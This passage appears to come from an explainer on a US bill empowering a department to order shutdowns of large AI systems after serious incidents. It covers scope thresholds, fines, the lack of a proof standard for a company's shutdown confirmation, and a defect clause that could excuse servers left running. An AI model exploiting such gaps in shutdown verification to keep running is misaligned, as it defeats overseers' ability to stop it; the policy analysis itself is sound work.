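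The bill covers AI systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power, if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It would not cover most operators of agent fleets, though it might cover their model suppliers. It also concerns stopping or restricting AI systems after serious incidents, rather than routine changes to an agent's permissions.

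The text Lieu posted, dated 13 July, sets no specific time limit for a shutdown. After an emergency order, the company must preserve the model's weights and its operating records, notify users and confirm that it has carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". An individual order could presumably include a deadline. A company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

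The bill also doesn't set a standard of proof for the company's confirmation. It doesn't mention receipts from each server, test requests or an observation period, so a company might confirm a shutdown once its central system has recorded the command, which is only C0. The department must then verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. That could produce evidence at C4 or C5, but the bill doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or how soon the department must collect it. The department could fill some of these gaps in its rules, or in the voluntary shutdown standards it would have to publish within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

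Under one clause, a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, the clause could excuse a company whose shutdown order never reached one group of servers, even if those servers kept running the model for weeks after the company noticed.
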